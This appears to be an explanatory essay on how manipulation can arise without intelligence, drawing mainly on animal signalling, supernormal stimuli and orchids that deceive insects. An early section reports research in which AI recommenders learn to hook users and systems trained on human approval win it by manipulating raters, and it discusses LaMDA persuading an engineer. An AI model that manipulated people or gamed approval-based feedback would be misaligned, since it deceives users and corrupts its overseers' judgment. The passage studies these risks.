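# How Little Capability a System Needs to Manipulate Human Judgment

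## What it means to manipulate without intelligence

Biologists use the word "manipulation" broadly, to mean changing another's behaviour in a way that benefits the manipulator but not the one manipulated. In a standard case, a cuckoo chick's begging triggers a reed warbler's feeding response. The warbler feeds the chick until it is several times the warbler's own size, and raises no young of its own. People use the same word for a telephone fraudster who poses as a bank's security officer and persuades a retired customer to move their savings to a "safe" account. Unlike the chick, the fraudster has some idea of what the customer knows, fears and is likely to ask next.

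If the fraud needs that idea, a machine must be fairly intelligent before it can manipulate people. Otherwise, the machine may need only what the chick has, which is a signal that fits a response already present in the receiver (the animal or person whose response the signal sets off) and a way to deliver it.

### Signals as manipulation

The biological use of the word "manipulation" comes mainly from the zoologists Richard Dawkins and John Krebs. In 1978 they attacked the view, which they attributed to earlier students of animal behaviour, that animals signal to share information and that both parties gain when signals are clear. They argued that natural selection favours what helps the individual that acts, so any cooperation needs a special explanation. They held that an animal signals to get the receiver to do something that benefits the signaller, and thought it "better to abandon the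 concept of information altogether". Searcy and Nowicki, who quote this line in *The Evolution of Animal Communication* (2005), report that the ethologist Robert Hinde called the target a straw man, and they judge that the cooperative view did not survive the attack.

Krebs and Dawkins (1984), in *Animal signals*, added the concept of mind-reading, by which they meant only that one animal uses tell-tale signs to predict what another will do. Noble (1999), in *Cooperation, Conflict and the Evolution of Communication*, gives the example of a dog that sees an opponent's bared teeth, expects an attack and runs. Once dogs respond to teeth in that way, a weak dog can bare its own and drive off a rival that it could never fight. The bluff depends on the victim's mind-reading, because a dog that ignored teeth would not be fooled, while the bluffing dog need not predict anything. Krebs and Dawkins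 held that in most cases mind-reading probably comes first and makes manipulation possible, though manipulation can evolve without it.

Krebs and Dawkins expected an arms race to follow. Receivers that fell for fewer bluffs would do better, so signallers would need more elaborate displays, adding growling, raised hair and staring to bared teeth. Hurd (2010), in *Honest Signaling*, describes the receiver's half of the race as growing "sales resistance". Where both parties want the same outcome, Krebs and Dawkins predicted that signals would instead become as quiet and take as little effort as possible while remaining detectable to the receiver. They called these signals "conspiratorial whispers".

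Searcy and Nowicki point out a gap in the 1978 argument. If signals were useless to receivers, receivers would evolve to ignore them, and signalling would stop. Noble examined this problem with a simple game in which the signaller knows whether a hidden state, such as the presence of food, is "high" or "low", and the receiver does not. Signalling costs the signaller C_S, and responding costs the receiver C_R. A response brings the signaller P_S and the receiver P_R, but only when the state is high. Their interests conflict when P_S and P_R have opposite signs. In Noble's models, signalling evolved only where it benefited both parties, and in the simple game the costly arms race never began.

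That result still allows for manipulation that exploits mostly honest signals. Hurd compares the receiver to someone in a city where 5% of all $20 bills are counterfeit and a $20 bill therefore always buys $19 worth of goods. People still benefit from accepting the bills, so the counterfeiter can keep passing fakes. Similarly, a warbler benefits on the whole from feeding open mouths in its nest, because most of the open mouths in warblers' nests belong to young warblers. A bank customer also benefits on the whole from listening when the bank calls.

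### Whether manipulation needs an intention

Searcy and Nowicki define deception without referring to mental states. It occurs when a receiver registers a signal Y, responds in a way that benefits the signaller and would be appropriate if Y meant X, and X is false. Some sentry birds, for example, give alarm calls when no predator is near, then take the food the flock leaves behind as it flees. Biologists call this functional deception. Intentional deception would require the caller to want the flock to hold a false belief. Searcy and Nowicki argue that the difference hardly matters for an evolutionary account, because a false alarm has the same benefits and drawbacks whether or not the caller can form an intention.

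The philosopher David Stove thought it an abuse of language to say that something manipulates without intending to. He wrote in 1992 that the moon influences the tides but cannot manipulate them, and that a cuckoo that influences a warbler and gains by it does not manipulate the warbler unless it intends the effect. Levin (1993), in *Stove on Gene Worship*, replied that Stove's case rests on a false dilemma. There is a third possibility, in which an influence exists because of its effect but nothing intends that effect. The moon's pull doesn't qualify, because its effect on the sea does not explain why the pull exists. A cuckoo chick's begging call does, because chicks have the call only because earlier chicks that called that way got more food from warblers, although no cuckoo ever had that effect in mind.

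Blackburn (1996), in *I Rather Think I Am A Darwinian*, agreed that Stove had misread a technical term, but found it "a little disingenuous" of Dawkins to rely on the technical sense when the everyday one had given his book its wider appeal. The complaint is fair, and it applies to any comparison of chicks with chatbots. Someone who defines manipulation as not requiring intention cannot then assign the blame that the word normally carries.

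People are normally blamed for manipulating others, and many philosophers build intention into the definition. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) roughly sorts most accounts into three groups, which treat manipulation as bypassing reason, as trickery or as pressure. Claudia Mills, for example, describes a manipulator who knowingly offers bad reasons disguised as good ones. All these accounts struggle with ordinary cases. Requiring manipulation to be hidden excludes nagging and guilt trips, which their targets can hardly fail to notice. But if every non-rational influence counts, even dressing up for a job interview is manipulation. Michael Klenk doesn't require the manipulator to have a plan, only to disregard whether the influence shows the target any reason to act.

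Researchers who study machines have often set intention aside. Carroll, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems*, break manipulation into incentive, intent, covertness and harm, and seek a way to measure each. A system has an incentive to influence people if doing so raises the reward it receives in training. It has intent if an observer can understand it as planning how its behaviour will affect some objective. A system can have the incentive without the intent. For example, a video recommender trained to keep people watching may do best by drawing them into a very long series, because people dislike abandoning something they have already spent hours on. This can happen without anyone at the company wanting it. Burtell and Woodside (2023), in *Artificial Influence*, drop intent from their definition of AI persuasion for a similar reason. One of their examples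 is Blake Lemoine, a Google engineer who became convinced in 2022 that the company's chatbot LaMDA was sentient, although Google did not want it to convince him of this.

A definition that covers both the warbler and the bank customer therefore cannot require intention. Manipulation is changing a target's behaviour or judgment to suit the manipulator, or the process that shaped it, by means that do not serve the target. Persuasion is changing what someone believes or does through communication, whether or not it serves them, so it includes manipulation through communication. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy favours a sense closer to everyday speech for moral questions, but allows that a neutral term may suit scientific studies of how organisms affect each other.

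Some evidence suggests that patients choose an operation more often when told that 90% of patients survive it than when told that 10% die. A surgeon who picks the wording to get consent manipulates the patient, even if the operation is the right choice, because the choice of wording gives the patient no information about whether it is.

The requirement about the process excludes accidents. An object that happens to trigger an animal's response does not manipulate the animal, though it reveals a response that a manipulator could use. LaMDA certainly persuaded Lemoine, but by the same test it manipulated him only if something in its training had favoured that kind of effect.

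This definition mainly leaves out guilt, which the law cannot set aside as easily. *Manipulation and the AI Act* (2025) attributes the missing intention to the designer, whose purposes may be clear from what the company says its app is for or from other evidence. It concedes that intention becomes more complicated once a deep learning system acts independently of its designer, and that an AI system has no "guilty mind" for a criminal court to find.

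### Three meanings of capability

A system's capability can refer to the device itself, meaning how much it can perceive, remember and predict, and how well it adapts while it acts. By this measure the chick, with its wide mouth and loud call, has very little capability. The fraudster has a great deal, and can change the story as soon as the customer hesitates.

They may also mean the process that built the device. Over many generations, the cuckoo chicks that got more food survived more often and passed on their way of begging. A chick's call can therefore closely fit the warbler's nervous system without any cuckoo knowing anything about warblers. One can argue that whatever intelligence there is here belongs to that process.

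A manipulator also needs access to the receiver. In *The Extended Cuckoo*, Spurrett quotes Dawkins's remark that the cuckoo chick's "ports of entry" are the host's sense organs. Some parasites live inside the host and can act on its brain directly, whereas the chick can use only sound and light. Its access is still excellent, because it sits in the nest, it has thrown out the other eggs and chicks, and the warbler keeps coming back. A fraudster first has to get the customer to pick up the phone. Dawkins also maintained that any nervous system can be subverted if it is treated in the right way. That may well be true, but it is of little use to a manipulator that cannot find the right treatment or cannot give it.

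Access affects what a machine learns as well as what it can do. Carroll and colleagues observe that a system will often have an incentive to change people if it can influence them easily, but probably won't if it has little power over them. Time also matters, because a recommender can't make a user addicted in a single step but has many opportunities to do so if its training rewards results over many steps.

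### Reflexes, choices and beliefs

Manipulators also differ in what they change. The easiest target to describe is a reflex or a percept, such as the warbler's feeding response or a person's glance at a flashing light, where the receiver doesn't have to decide anything.

A choice is an act, such as making a purchase, clicking a link or signing a consent form. People can choose differently without changing their minds about anything that matters to them, as patients do when they hear about their chances of survival instead of their chances of death.

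A considered belief is a view that someone has thought about, can give reasons for and would probably still hold next week. Lemoine's belief about LaMDA was a considered belief. It grew over a series of conversations, and he went public with it after his supervisor dismissed it.

Success with one of these targets is weak evidence of success with another. Burtell and Woodside, drawing on the psychologist Carl Hovland, note that a person may seem persuaded yet show no lasting change in behaviour. Researchers who study beliefs commonly ask people to rate their agreement with a statement from 0 to 100, then report the effect as the difference in percentage points from a control group that did not get the message.

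Losing the savings involves all three targets. The customer turns to a ringing phone, comes to believe that the caller works for the bank, and chooses to transfer the money. Only the false belief seems to require a mind at the other end of the line.

### Biases, optimisers and language models

A sensory bias is a tendency of a receiver's senses or nervous system to respond more to some stimuli than to others. The tendency exists before anyone exploits it. For example, human eyes turned towards sudden movement at the edge of view long before advertisers used animation to attract attention. A bias like this, which acts early in perception and before any deliberation, is a receptor-level bias. The term does not cover habits such as trusting doctors.

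A supernormal stimulus is an exaggerated stimulus that draws a stronger response than the natural stimulus the response evolved for. For instance, an oystercatcher will leave its own egg and try to sit on a giant dummy egg.

An optimiser is a process that tunes a signal by keeping what works. A very simple example is an A/B test, in which a web shop shows half its visitors one wording of a button and half another, then keeps the wording that more people press. Natural selection and machine-learning training are also optimisers. Feedback is information about how receivers responded, which the optimiser uses to choose the next signal. The shop's feedback is a count of presses, and the test works just as well if nobody in the shop knows why people prefer one wording.

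Many of the machines that influence people are narrow AI systems, which do only one kind of task, such as ranking posts. Language models, which can do a wider range of tasks, are programs that calculate from a stretch of text how likely each possible next word or piece of a word is. A language model writes by picking a likely piece, adding it to the text and calculating again. Its parameters are the numbers in that calculation that training adjusts to improve the predictions. A small language model has up to about 10 billion parameters and can run on a good personal computer. Even training only to predict text can teach a model something about influence because, as Carroll and colleagues note, the human writing it learns to imitate includes manipulative writing.

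Post-training then shapes how the model behaves. Developers may ask people to compare pairs of answers and adjust the parameters so that the model gives more answers of the preferred kind. A reward model, which learns to predict how good a response is by some measure, often replaces the people. Carroll and colleagues warn that when human approval serves as feedback, a system can sometimes win it by manipulating the people who give it. The number of parameters describes only the device, so two copies of one small model may have very different effects on people if developers have trained one further on which messages win agreement, or if one talks to the same person every evening and the other answers a single question.

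## Frogs, beetles and gull chicks: responses set off by the wrong thing

A beer bottle has no abilities, yet it can set off a beetle's mating behaviour. In September 1981 the entomologists Darryl Gwynne and David Rentz were working near Dongara in Western Australia, where drivers often threw bottles out of their cars. According to Australian Geographic's *Australia’s beer-loving jewel beetle*, they saw male jewel beetles flying in search of the large, flightless females. Some of the males landed on "stubbies", short brown beer bottles, and tried to mate with them.

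Gwynne and Rentz then laid four stubbies on open ground and reported the result in a short 1983 note. KUNC's *The Love That Dared Not Speak Its Name* (2013) quotes their count of six males on the bottles, none of which left until the researchers removed it. One male clung to his bottle while ants bit his genitals. Female jewel beetles are golden brown, much larger than males, and have small dimples all over their backs. The stubbies were also golden brown, even larger, and had rows of small bumps near the base.

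Scientific American's *IgNobel Prize WINNER* notes that wine bottles of a different brown attracted no beetles. Gwynne and Rentz suggested that the stubby was a supernormal stimulus, browner and shinier than any real female. They didn't vary the colour, size and bumps separately, so their note can't show which mattered. KUNC reports that brewers later removed the bumps to protect the beetles, but others treat this as a rumour.

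A shiny brown object of roughly the right kind is enough to attract a male searching for a mate, and before people left bottles in the bush, almost every such object was a female. The bottle does not manipulate him, because neither design nor evolution shaped it to attract him.

### Gull chicks and giant eggs

Herring gull chicks peck at a red spot on the parent's yellow bill, and the parent responds by bringing up food. In the 1940s the Dutch zoologist Niko Tinbergen showed newly hatched chicks cardboard gull heads with patches of various colours and counted the pecks. At the time, zoologists disagreed about "releasers", Konrad Lorenz's term for features that set off a fixed response in another animal. In *Social Releasers and the Experimental Method Required for Their Study* (1948), Tinbergen defended the concept against the ornithologist A. L. Rand but agreed that it needed more experiments.

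Tinbergen's chicks pecked more at a black patch than at a red one, as ten Cate, Bruins and colleagues point out in *Tinbergen revisited* (2009), although textbooks often cite the patch experiment as proof that chicks prefer red. Tinbergen later blamed his method, because he had shown the red-patched head more often than the others, and he adjusted his figures to allow for this. In later accounts, he also described showing every head equally often, an experiment he never carried out. Carel ten Cate had the original data sheets, which Tinbergen had left behind in Leiden, according to a blog post by ten Cate's former doctoral student Machteld (2013). In a separate essay, ten Cate traced how Tinbergen's accounts departed further from those data over the years.

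Ten Cate and colleagues tested chicks with replicas of the old models. When they showed the red patch more often than the others, the chicks lost interest in it disproportionately fast and did not peck at it most. When they showed all the patches equally often, the chicks pecked most at red. Tinbergen was therefore right that the chicks prefer red, although his own data had not shown it.

In 1950 Tinbergen and Perdeck reported that the chicks pecked most at a long, thin red rod with three white bands near the tip, though it hardly resembled a gull. Ross-Smith (2009), in *Pecking Response in Lesser Black-backed Gull Chicks Larus fuscus*, repeated the test on a related species, using 31 chicks from an incubator. In 30 seconds the chicks pecked the rod an average of 21.7 times and a card model of an adult's head 17.1 times.

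The size of this effect varied a lot between her experiments. In one, the rod drew twice as many pecks as the head (20.9 against 10.4). In another, it drew 22.0 against 20.1, not a significant difference. Five of the six models in that experiment had at least three of the rod's features, and Ross-Smith suspects that such attractive models made the chicks peck more in general. On most of this evidence, the rod is a stronger stimulus than the head, but chicks still peck readily at the head.

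When Ross-Smith added the rod's features to the card head one at a time, white stripes increased pecking most. Red seemed to come next, and making the bill longer or thinner did almost nothing. A card model of the parent's bill seen from below drew only 16.2 pecks. This counts against Tinbergen and Perdeck's explanation that the rod works because it resembles what a crouching chick sees, a thin bill with a long spot. Ross-Smith found some support for another explanation, that chicks have an inborn preference for food such as worms, which are also thin, reddish and ringed. Earlier researchers had noticed that chicks peeped at model heads but were fairly quiet while pecking at rods, as if they took the rod for food and not for a parent. Ross-Smith could not rule out that the response is an accident of the chick's nervous system.

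Adult gulls make similar mistakes with eggs. A gull that sees an egg just outside its nest will try to roll it back in. In the 1950s and 1960s, Tinbergen's former student Gerard Baerends took about 200 dummy eggs to a colony on the Dutch island of Terschelling. Ruwet (1999), in *L'univers du goéland argenté (Larus argentatus)*, describes how Baerends and his colleague Drent offered the gulls pairs of dummies to find out which features they used. The gulls ignored flat eggs and disliked square ones, but worked hard to retrieve big ones with rounded corners. The University of Groningen's *Baerends' eggs* adds that colour hardly mattered to them, although Ross-Smith lists both size and colour among the egg features that draw supernormal responses from birds.

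A preference for big eggs probably does a gull very little harm in normal conditions, because no egg near its nest is ever much too big. There has therefore been little selection pressure for an upper limit on the preference.

### Why exaggeration works

Psychologists use an effect called peak shift to explain how such preferences can arise through learning. When an animal is rewarded for responding to one stimulus but not to a similar one, it often responds most strongly to a stimulus that differs even more from the unrewarded one. In a 1959 experiment, Hanson rewarded pigeons for pecking a key when it was lit yellowish green, but not when the light was slightly yellower. The pigeons later pecked most at a light that was greener than the rewarded one.

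The psychologist Kenneth Spence had proposed an explanation in 1937. Rewarded training creates a tendency to respond, which is strongest for the rewarded stimulus and weaker for stimuli less like it. Unrewarded training creates a similar tendency not to respond. The animal's behaviour reflects the first tendency minus the second.

Suppose that an animal gets food at stimuli of size 10 and nothing at size 8. The positive tendency is a bell curve centred on 10, with a height of 1 and a standard deviation of 2. The negative tendency is a bell curve of the same width centred on 8, with a height of 0.5. The response to a stimulus of size x is then

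R(x) = exp(−(x − 10)²/8) − 0.5 × exp(−(x − 8)²/8)

which gives these values:

| Size of stimulus | Positive tendency | Negative tendency | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0.607 | 0.500 | 0.107 |
| 10 | 1.000 | 0.303 | 0.697 |
| 10.6 | 0.956 | 0.215 | 0.741 |
| 12 | 0.607 | 0.068 | 0.539 |

The response peaks near 10.6, a size the animal never encountered in training. Between 10 and 10.6, the positive tendency falls only slightly, because a bell curve is almost flat at its top. The negative curve is steep there, so the negative tendency falls by almost a third. If the negative curve were as tall as the positive one, the peak would move further, to about 11.1.

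However, the animal responds less at size 12 than at size 10. *Peak Shift Discrimination Learning as a Mechanism of Signal Evolution* (Lynn, Cnaani and Papaj, 2005) accordingly defines peak shift as a preference that is directional but limited. Ross-Smith found a similar limit in gull chicks, which pecked most at rods 3 to 4.5 mm thick and less at rods of 1 mm or 12 mm.

Her chicks had not learned to prefer rods, so peak shift in the strict sense can't explain their behaviour. But natural selection can have the same effect as training if chicks that peck at the right things get fed and survive. Some researchers regard inborn supernormal responses and peak shift as essentially the same phenomenon, while Ross-Smith suggests that they lie on a continuum, with learning playing a larger part at one end. Some preferences appear very early. In an experiment in *Assessing preferences for adult versus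 juvenile features in young animals*, 35 of the 46 newly hatched domestic chicks that made a choice went first to the larger red object, though a second experiment found no significant preference in first choices.

### Preferences nobody selected for

Peak shift explains a stronger response to more of the same feature, but not a response to something entirely new, such as white bands that no parent gull has on its bill. Anthony Arak and Magnus Enquist showed in 1993 how such responses might arise. They simulated receivers as small neural networks, in which simple units pass signals to each other through connections of varying strength. The program randomly changed the connections and kept the networks that were better at responding to the right signal and ignoring the wrong ones.

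Arak and Enquist then tested the networks on patterns they had never met. Some of these drew a stronger response than the signal the program had selected for. These were hidden preferences, which have no effect until a suitable stimulus turns up. They arise because selection acts only on a receiver's responses to the stimuli it meets. A network also has some response to every other possible pattern, and nothing keeps all of those responses weak.

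If signals can change too, signallers that happen to match a hidden preference do better, and signals may become exaggerated even though the exaggeration carries no information for the receiver. Real nervous systems are far more complicated than these networks, so the simulations show only that hidden preferences need no special cause. They also suggest that an optimiser could find a hidden preference without understanding the receiver. Researchers have since used optimisers in much the same way on images and human vision.

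### Exploiting the senses in courtship

Biologists call it sensory exploitation when a signal evolves to fit a bias the receiver already had. To demonstrate it, they need to show that the bias existed before the signal.

The best-known case is the túngara frog of Central America. A male's call is a falling whine, sometimes followed by one or more short "chucks". When the biologist Michael Ryan and his colleagues played recordings from two loudspeakers, females usually approached the one that played the whine with chucks. This preference comes partly from a bias in the ear's receptors. One of the frog's hearing organs responds best to a pitch slightly below that of the average chuck, so the deeper chucks of larger males excite it more.

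Ryan and Stanley Rand then tested females of a related species, *Physalaemus coloradorum*, whose males do not chuck. They added túngara chucks to recordings of that species' own call, and the females preferred the altered calls. Ross-Smith explains that this suggests the preference is older than the chuck. If the two species inherited the preference from a common ancestor, the túngara male evolved a sound that females were already inclined to like.

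Santiago Ron challenged this order of events in 2008, after comparing more of the frog's relatives. Two species may share a preference because their common ancestor had it, but they may also have evolved it separately, which is more plausible if other close relatives lack it. The túngara frog's preference could then have evolved alongside the chuck. Ron argued that the evidence did not clearly support sensory exploitation as the origin of the preference. His challenge concerns the chuck's history and does not affect the playback result. Females of *P. coloradorum* still respond more to a sound that their own males never make, and a signaller could exploit that response.

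Alexandra Basolo found a similar preference in fish in 1990. Male swordtails have a long, coloured extension on the tail fin, while males of the related platyfish have none. Basolo attached plastic swords to male platyfish, some coloured and some transparent, so that every male carried the same extra weight. Female platyfish preferred the males with coloured swords. Basolo later found the same preference in a more distant relative that also lacks a sword, which makes it less likely that the platyfish preference is left over from ancestors that had swords and lost them.

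The clearest account of what a male exploits concerns a water mite, *Neumania papillator*, about half a millimetre long. It hunts by holding its front four legs out in the water and grabbing at small crustaceans when it feels their vibrations. Heather Proctor (1991) noticed that a courting male trembles his legs near a female, and that she often turns and clutches him as though he were prey. If he is exploiting her hunting response, hungry females should do this more often. Proctor fed some females and not others, and the hungry ones turned towards males and grabbed them significantly more often.

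The grab doesn't hurt the male, and it probably helps him. The mites' eyes can't form images, so he learns from being grabbed that a female is directly in front of him and that it is worth putting down his packets of sperm. Proctor also compared 28 characteristics across related mites to find out whether the hunting posture had evolved before the trembling. The order remains uncertain because two family trees fitted equally well, one in which the posture came first and one in which both appeared in the same ancestor.

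Selection has tuned the male mite to tremble at roughly the right rate, so he needs no model of what the female senses or why she responds. But trembling only makes her grab him. Females stop hunting and begin courtship only after a chemical signal from the sperm packets reaches them, and even then they only sometimes take up the sperm. The same limit applies to the beetles, gulls and frogs. Each stimulus sets off a response the animal already has, and none of these experiments suggests that a signaller could find a stimulus to produce whatever behaviour it chose.

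### Receivers that adapt

An exaggerated signal sometimes fails. When researchers played cuckoo chicks' begging calls to barn swallows, which cuckoos seldom use as hosts, the parents did not bring more food and the males brought less, according to *Supernormal Stimulus Begging Calls of Brood‐Parasitic Nestlings Depress the Parental Care*.

Receivers may evolve a way around a trick that works. They often can't ignore the signal, since a female mite that never grabbed at vibrations would starve, but they could become better at telling the real stimulus from the imitation. Female sea lampreys, for example, find spawning grounds by following a substance that larvae release, and males release the same substance to attract them. Females tell males from larvae by a second compound in the male's scent.

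Constantino Macías Garcia and Elvia Ramirez (2005) found evidence of such a change in the Goodeidae, a family of small fish. In some species the male has a yellow band at the end of his tail that looks like a damselfly larva, which females eat. The band attracts females to the male as a mate, but it also makes them try to feed on it. Macías Garcia and Ramirez compared several species and found that females tried to feed on the band less in species where it was more conspicuous, while its sexual attraction was about the same in all of them. Selection seems to have separated the two responses, so that females could keep catching larvae without mistaking males for food.

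The band is also a burden to the males that display it, and Macías Garcia and Ramirez argued that it can therefore become an honest signal. If males in poor condition can't maintain a bright band, a female that prefers bright bands tends to get a healthier mate. By the definition used here, the band then no longer manipulates her, although it began as an imitation of her prey. Such a change takes many generations, and the jewel beetles had probably lived with stubbies for only a few decades when Gwynne and Rentz found them.

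## Orchids that attract male insects by imitating females

A male insect that tries to mate with an orchid makes much the same mistake as the jewel beetle that tries to mate with a beer bottle, except that natural selection has shaped the orchid to cause the mistake. The male carries the orchid's pollen and gets neither food nor offspring in return. The orchid manipulates him by the definition used here, although it has no nervous system.

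Francisco and Ascensão (2024), in *Osmophore Structure and Labellum Micromorphology in Ophrys speculum (Orchidaceae)*, put the number of orchid species that deceive their pollinators at 6,500 to 8,000, about a third of the family. Most of them look or smell like flowers that offer food. Sexual deception, in which the flower imitates a female insect, has evolved in at least 22 genera.

### From scent to pollen

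The mirror orchid, *Ophrys speculum*, grows around the Mediterranean and depends on males of a single wasp species for pollination. Its scent draws a male from a distance. Closer up, he meets the lip, an enlarged petal with a shiny blue centre and a fringe of long hairs. Francisco and Ascensão compared the flower with a female wasp under the microscope and found that grooves near the base of the lip resemble the veins of her folded wings. Two shiny black knobs resemble the plates that cover her wing bases. People can see these likenesses, but the comparison can't show which of them the male notices.

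The male lands and tries to mate with the lip, and packets of pollen stick to his body. The orchid benefits only if the pollen reaches another flower of the same species, so the flowers must fool a male twice, as *Morphological Continua Make Poor Species* points out.

Many of the males that an orchid attracts leave before they can pollinate it. In the Australian orchid *Drakaea livida*, the lip is hinged, and a male that flips it touches the column, which holds the pollen. *Three Chemically Distinct Floral Ecotypes in Drakaea livida* (Weinstein, Bohman and colleagues, 2022) reports that of 60 wasps of one species that approached these flowers, 45% landed, 42% flipped the lip and 30% tried to mate.

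Scent matters most in attracting the male to the flower. Vereecken (2011) describes earlier experiments in which males kept approaching flowers hidden behind mesh or velvet that let the scent through. In his own group's tests, male bees regularly tried to mate with small plastic beads carrying synthetic scent. Shape and texture seem to matter more once the male arrives and has to touch the right part of the flower.

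### How few compounds it takes

An *Ophrys* flower gives off more than 100 compounds, and only a few of them set off mating behaviour. To find these, chemists pass the scent through a gas chromatograph, a long heated tube from which the compounds emerge one after another. Half of the flow goes to a detector and half over a male's severed antenna, mounted between two electrodes. A change in voltage shows that the antenna has responded to the compound then emerging. Antennae can also respond to compounds that don't attract males, so the chemists then put a synthetic version of the compound on a dummy and present it to free-flying males.

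Florian Schiestl and his colleagues used this method in 1999 on the early spider orchid, *Ophrys sphegodes*, and the solitary bee that pollinates it. Bohman, Weinstein and colleagues (2020) report in *Identification of (Z)-8-Heptadecene and n-Pentadecane* that the antennae responded to 14 compounds that the orchid shares with the female bee. All 14 were alkanes or alkenes, long chains of carbon and hydrogen found in the waxy coating of plants and insects. An alkene, unlike an alkane, has a double bond somewhere along the chain.

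Schiestl, Ayasse and colleagues (2000), in *Sex pheromone mimicry in the early spider orchid (Ophrys sphegodes)*, tested alkanes and alkenes separately on dummies. Alkenes drew significantly more approaches and pounces, while alkanes alone did no better than a dummy without scent. The two together worked best. A related orchid, *Ophrys exaltata*, attracts its bee pollinator with just three alkenes.

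The Australian orchid *Chiloglottis trapeziformis* needs only one compound to attract male wasps. Schiestl, Peakall and colleagues (2003) identified it in *The Chemistry of Sexual Deception in an Orchid-Wasp Pollination System* and found that females of the pollinating wasp also make it. Franke, Ibarra and colleagues (2009) named it chiloglottone 1 in *The discovery of 2,5-dialkylcyclohexan-1,3-diones*. The molecule has only 31 atoms, and the pure synthetic compound attracts males in the field.

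The wasp's way of life helps to explain why so little is enough to attract the males. Females have no wings and spend most of their adult lives underground. When a female is ready to mate, she climbs to a prominent perch and releases the compound. Males usually arrive within seconds, and the first one carries her off. A male that stopped to check would probably often lose her to a rival, so selection has favoured males that act on the scent at once. The male already has most of the complicated behaviour, such as tracking the scent, landing and positioning himself, so the orchid only has to trigger it.

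The proportions of two compounds in a signal can matter as much as their identity. *The role of volatiles in plant communication* (Bouwmeester, Schuurink and colleagues, 2019) describes *Caladenia crebra*, an orchid whose scent includes four unusual sulphur compounds. A 10:1 blend of two of them attracts males of the wasp species that pollinates the orchid and makes them try to mate. A 1:1 blend of the same two attracts a different wasp, which pollinates another *Caladenia*. In a third species, *Caladenia plicata*, replacing one compound with its mirror image removed almost all of the scent's attraction.

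### A plastic flower with the right scent

Experiments on another Australian orchid, *Cryptostylis ovata*, separate the steps of the deception. The orchid's only pollinator is a large wasp, *Lissopimpla excelsa*, commonly called the orchid dupe wasp. Researchers already knew that an acid in the flower brought males close, but something else had to make them land and mate.

Phillips, van Kints and colleagues (2025), in *Pollination by sexual deception via pro‐pheromone mimicry?*, printed plastic copies of the flower in red, the main colour of both the flower and the female wasp. They put synthetic scent on a copy, set it out for three minutes and counted the males that approached, landed or tried to mate. They then moved at least 10 metres before the next trial, because males soon lose interest in a spot where they have been fooled. Twelve trials with each scent gave these totals:

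| Scent on the plastic flower | Approached without landing | Landed | Of those that landed, tried to mate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solvent only | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Acid | 21 | 1 | 0 |
| Three aldehydes | 5 | 1 | 0 |
| Acid and three aldehydes | 19 | 27 | 8 |

The acid attracts the male, and the aldehydes make him land and mate, but only if the acid is present. The rows are only roughly comparable because the trials took place on different days and the wasps' keenness varies from day to day. However, the full blend also drew significantly more landings than a standard blend the team tested over the same two days.

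The aldehydes on each plastic copy weighed about 0.003 milligrams, far less than a grain of salt. Of the males that landed on these scented copies, 30% tried to mate. In an earlier study of patches of real flowers, 33% tried to mate with the first flower they visited.

The plant may not make the aldehydes itself. Its flowers contain large amounts of two waxy alkenes, which would produce two of the aldehydes and probably the third if oxygen in the air split them at the double bond. Phillips and colleagues suggest that the aldehydes form this way, as the sex pheromones of some insects do, but they have not yet shown it in the flower. They propose testing whether antioxidants would stop the reaction.

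### How the trick could begin

An orchid would be very unlikely to evolve a bee's scent from nothing. Schiestl and Cozzolino (2008), in *Evolution of sexual mimicry in the orchid subtribe orchidinae*, looked for alkenes in the flowers of 20 orchid species, most of which do not deceive insects sexually, and found them in 18, often only in traces. Given the species' family tree, the simplest explanation was that their common ancestor already made alkenes and two species later lost them. Alkenes probably first functioned as part of the wax that keeps plants from drying out.

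The four species that rely mainly on male bees made significantly more alkenes, and more kinds of alkenes, than the rest. The lip of an *Ophrys sphegodes* flower held about 380 nanograms of alkenes, compared with less than 2 nanograms for a lip of *Orchis mascula*, which mostly attracts female bees looking for food.

Schiestl and Cozzolino describe the likely origin of this mimicry as sensory exploitation, since males already responded to alkenes from females. A flower with slightly more of the right alkenes might occasionally have attracted a passing male and so spread more of its pollen. Its descendants would have inherited the scent, and selection could have increased the amount and adjusted the blend over many generations, with no feedback other than the number of seeds.

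The survey shows that the raw material for the imitation existed, but not that a partial imitation ever fooled a bee. The deeper branches of the family tree are also uncertain, so Schiestl and Cozzolino could not tell whether *Ophrys* evolved its high alkene production independently or inherited it from an ancestor shared with *Serapias*, another genus that attracts male bees.

Small genetic changes could then have adapted the scent to new insects. Enzymes called desaturases put the double bond into the chain, and Bohman and colleagues report that the activity of particular desaturase genes in two *Ophrys* species correlates with the kinds of alkene each species makes. *The Biosynthesis of Unusual Floral Volatiles and Blends Involved in Orchid Pollination* (Wong, Pichersky and Peakall, 2017) suggests a similar origin for the sulphur compounds of *Caladenia crebra*. In another plant, a few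 substitutions are enough to turn a common type of enzyme into one that could do the necessary chemistry.

### Copies that males prefer

Male wasps made more than twice as many attempts to mate in response to the mirror orchid's scent as to the female wasp's, according to Susan Milius in Science News. Biologists once assumed that a flower's scent must be an inferior copy, which males would ignore whenever real females were present, but Ayasse, Schiestl and colleagues (2003) found the opposite in this orchid. The orchid's overall blend differed significantly from the female's, but this had little effect because a few rare compounds triggered most of the males' response.

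In *The evolution of imperfect floral mimicry*, Vereecken and Schiestl (2008) examined how an imperfect match might benefit an orchid. They studied *Ophrys exaltata* and the bee that pollinates it, *Colletes cunicularius*, in 15 orchid populations, and found that the flowers' scent did not quite match that of local females. Science News' *Better than a local lady* reports that males preferred the scent of females from elsewhere to that of local ones, and preferred the orchid's scent to both. Males also preferred a mixture of the three main compounds of the female scent in the orchid's proportions, so the proportions were responsible for the preference.

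A preference for unfamiliar females may help males avoid mating with relatives, and the orchid benefits from that preference. It is less clear why males also preferred the orchid to females from elsewhere, unless its scent was even less familiar. Either way, selection favored the scents that led males to move the most pollen, however closely those scents matched a local female's. The males' preference resembles that of gull chicks for a red rod over a model of their parent's head, although the orchid's scent differs from a female's in the proportions of its compounds.

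### What the males lose and learn

Most males waste only a few minutes. Anne Gaskett and her colleagues reported in 2008 that *Cryptostylis* flowers can make males ejaculate, so some visitors also waste sperm. Phillips and colleagues know of only one other orchid with this effect, a South African species that deceives beetles.

Males can't easily protect themselves by becoming choosier about scent. *How an orchid harms its pollinator* (Wong and Schiestl, 2002) reports field experiments with *Chiloglottis trapeziformis* in which males could not tell the orchid from a female but learned to avoid places where orchids grew. This avoidance can also harm females, since a wingless female calling from among the orchids depends on a male coming to her.

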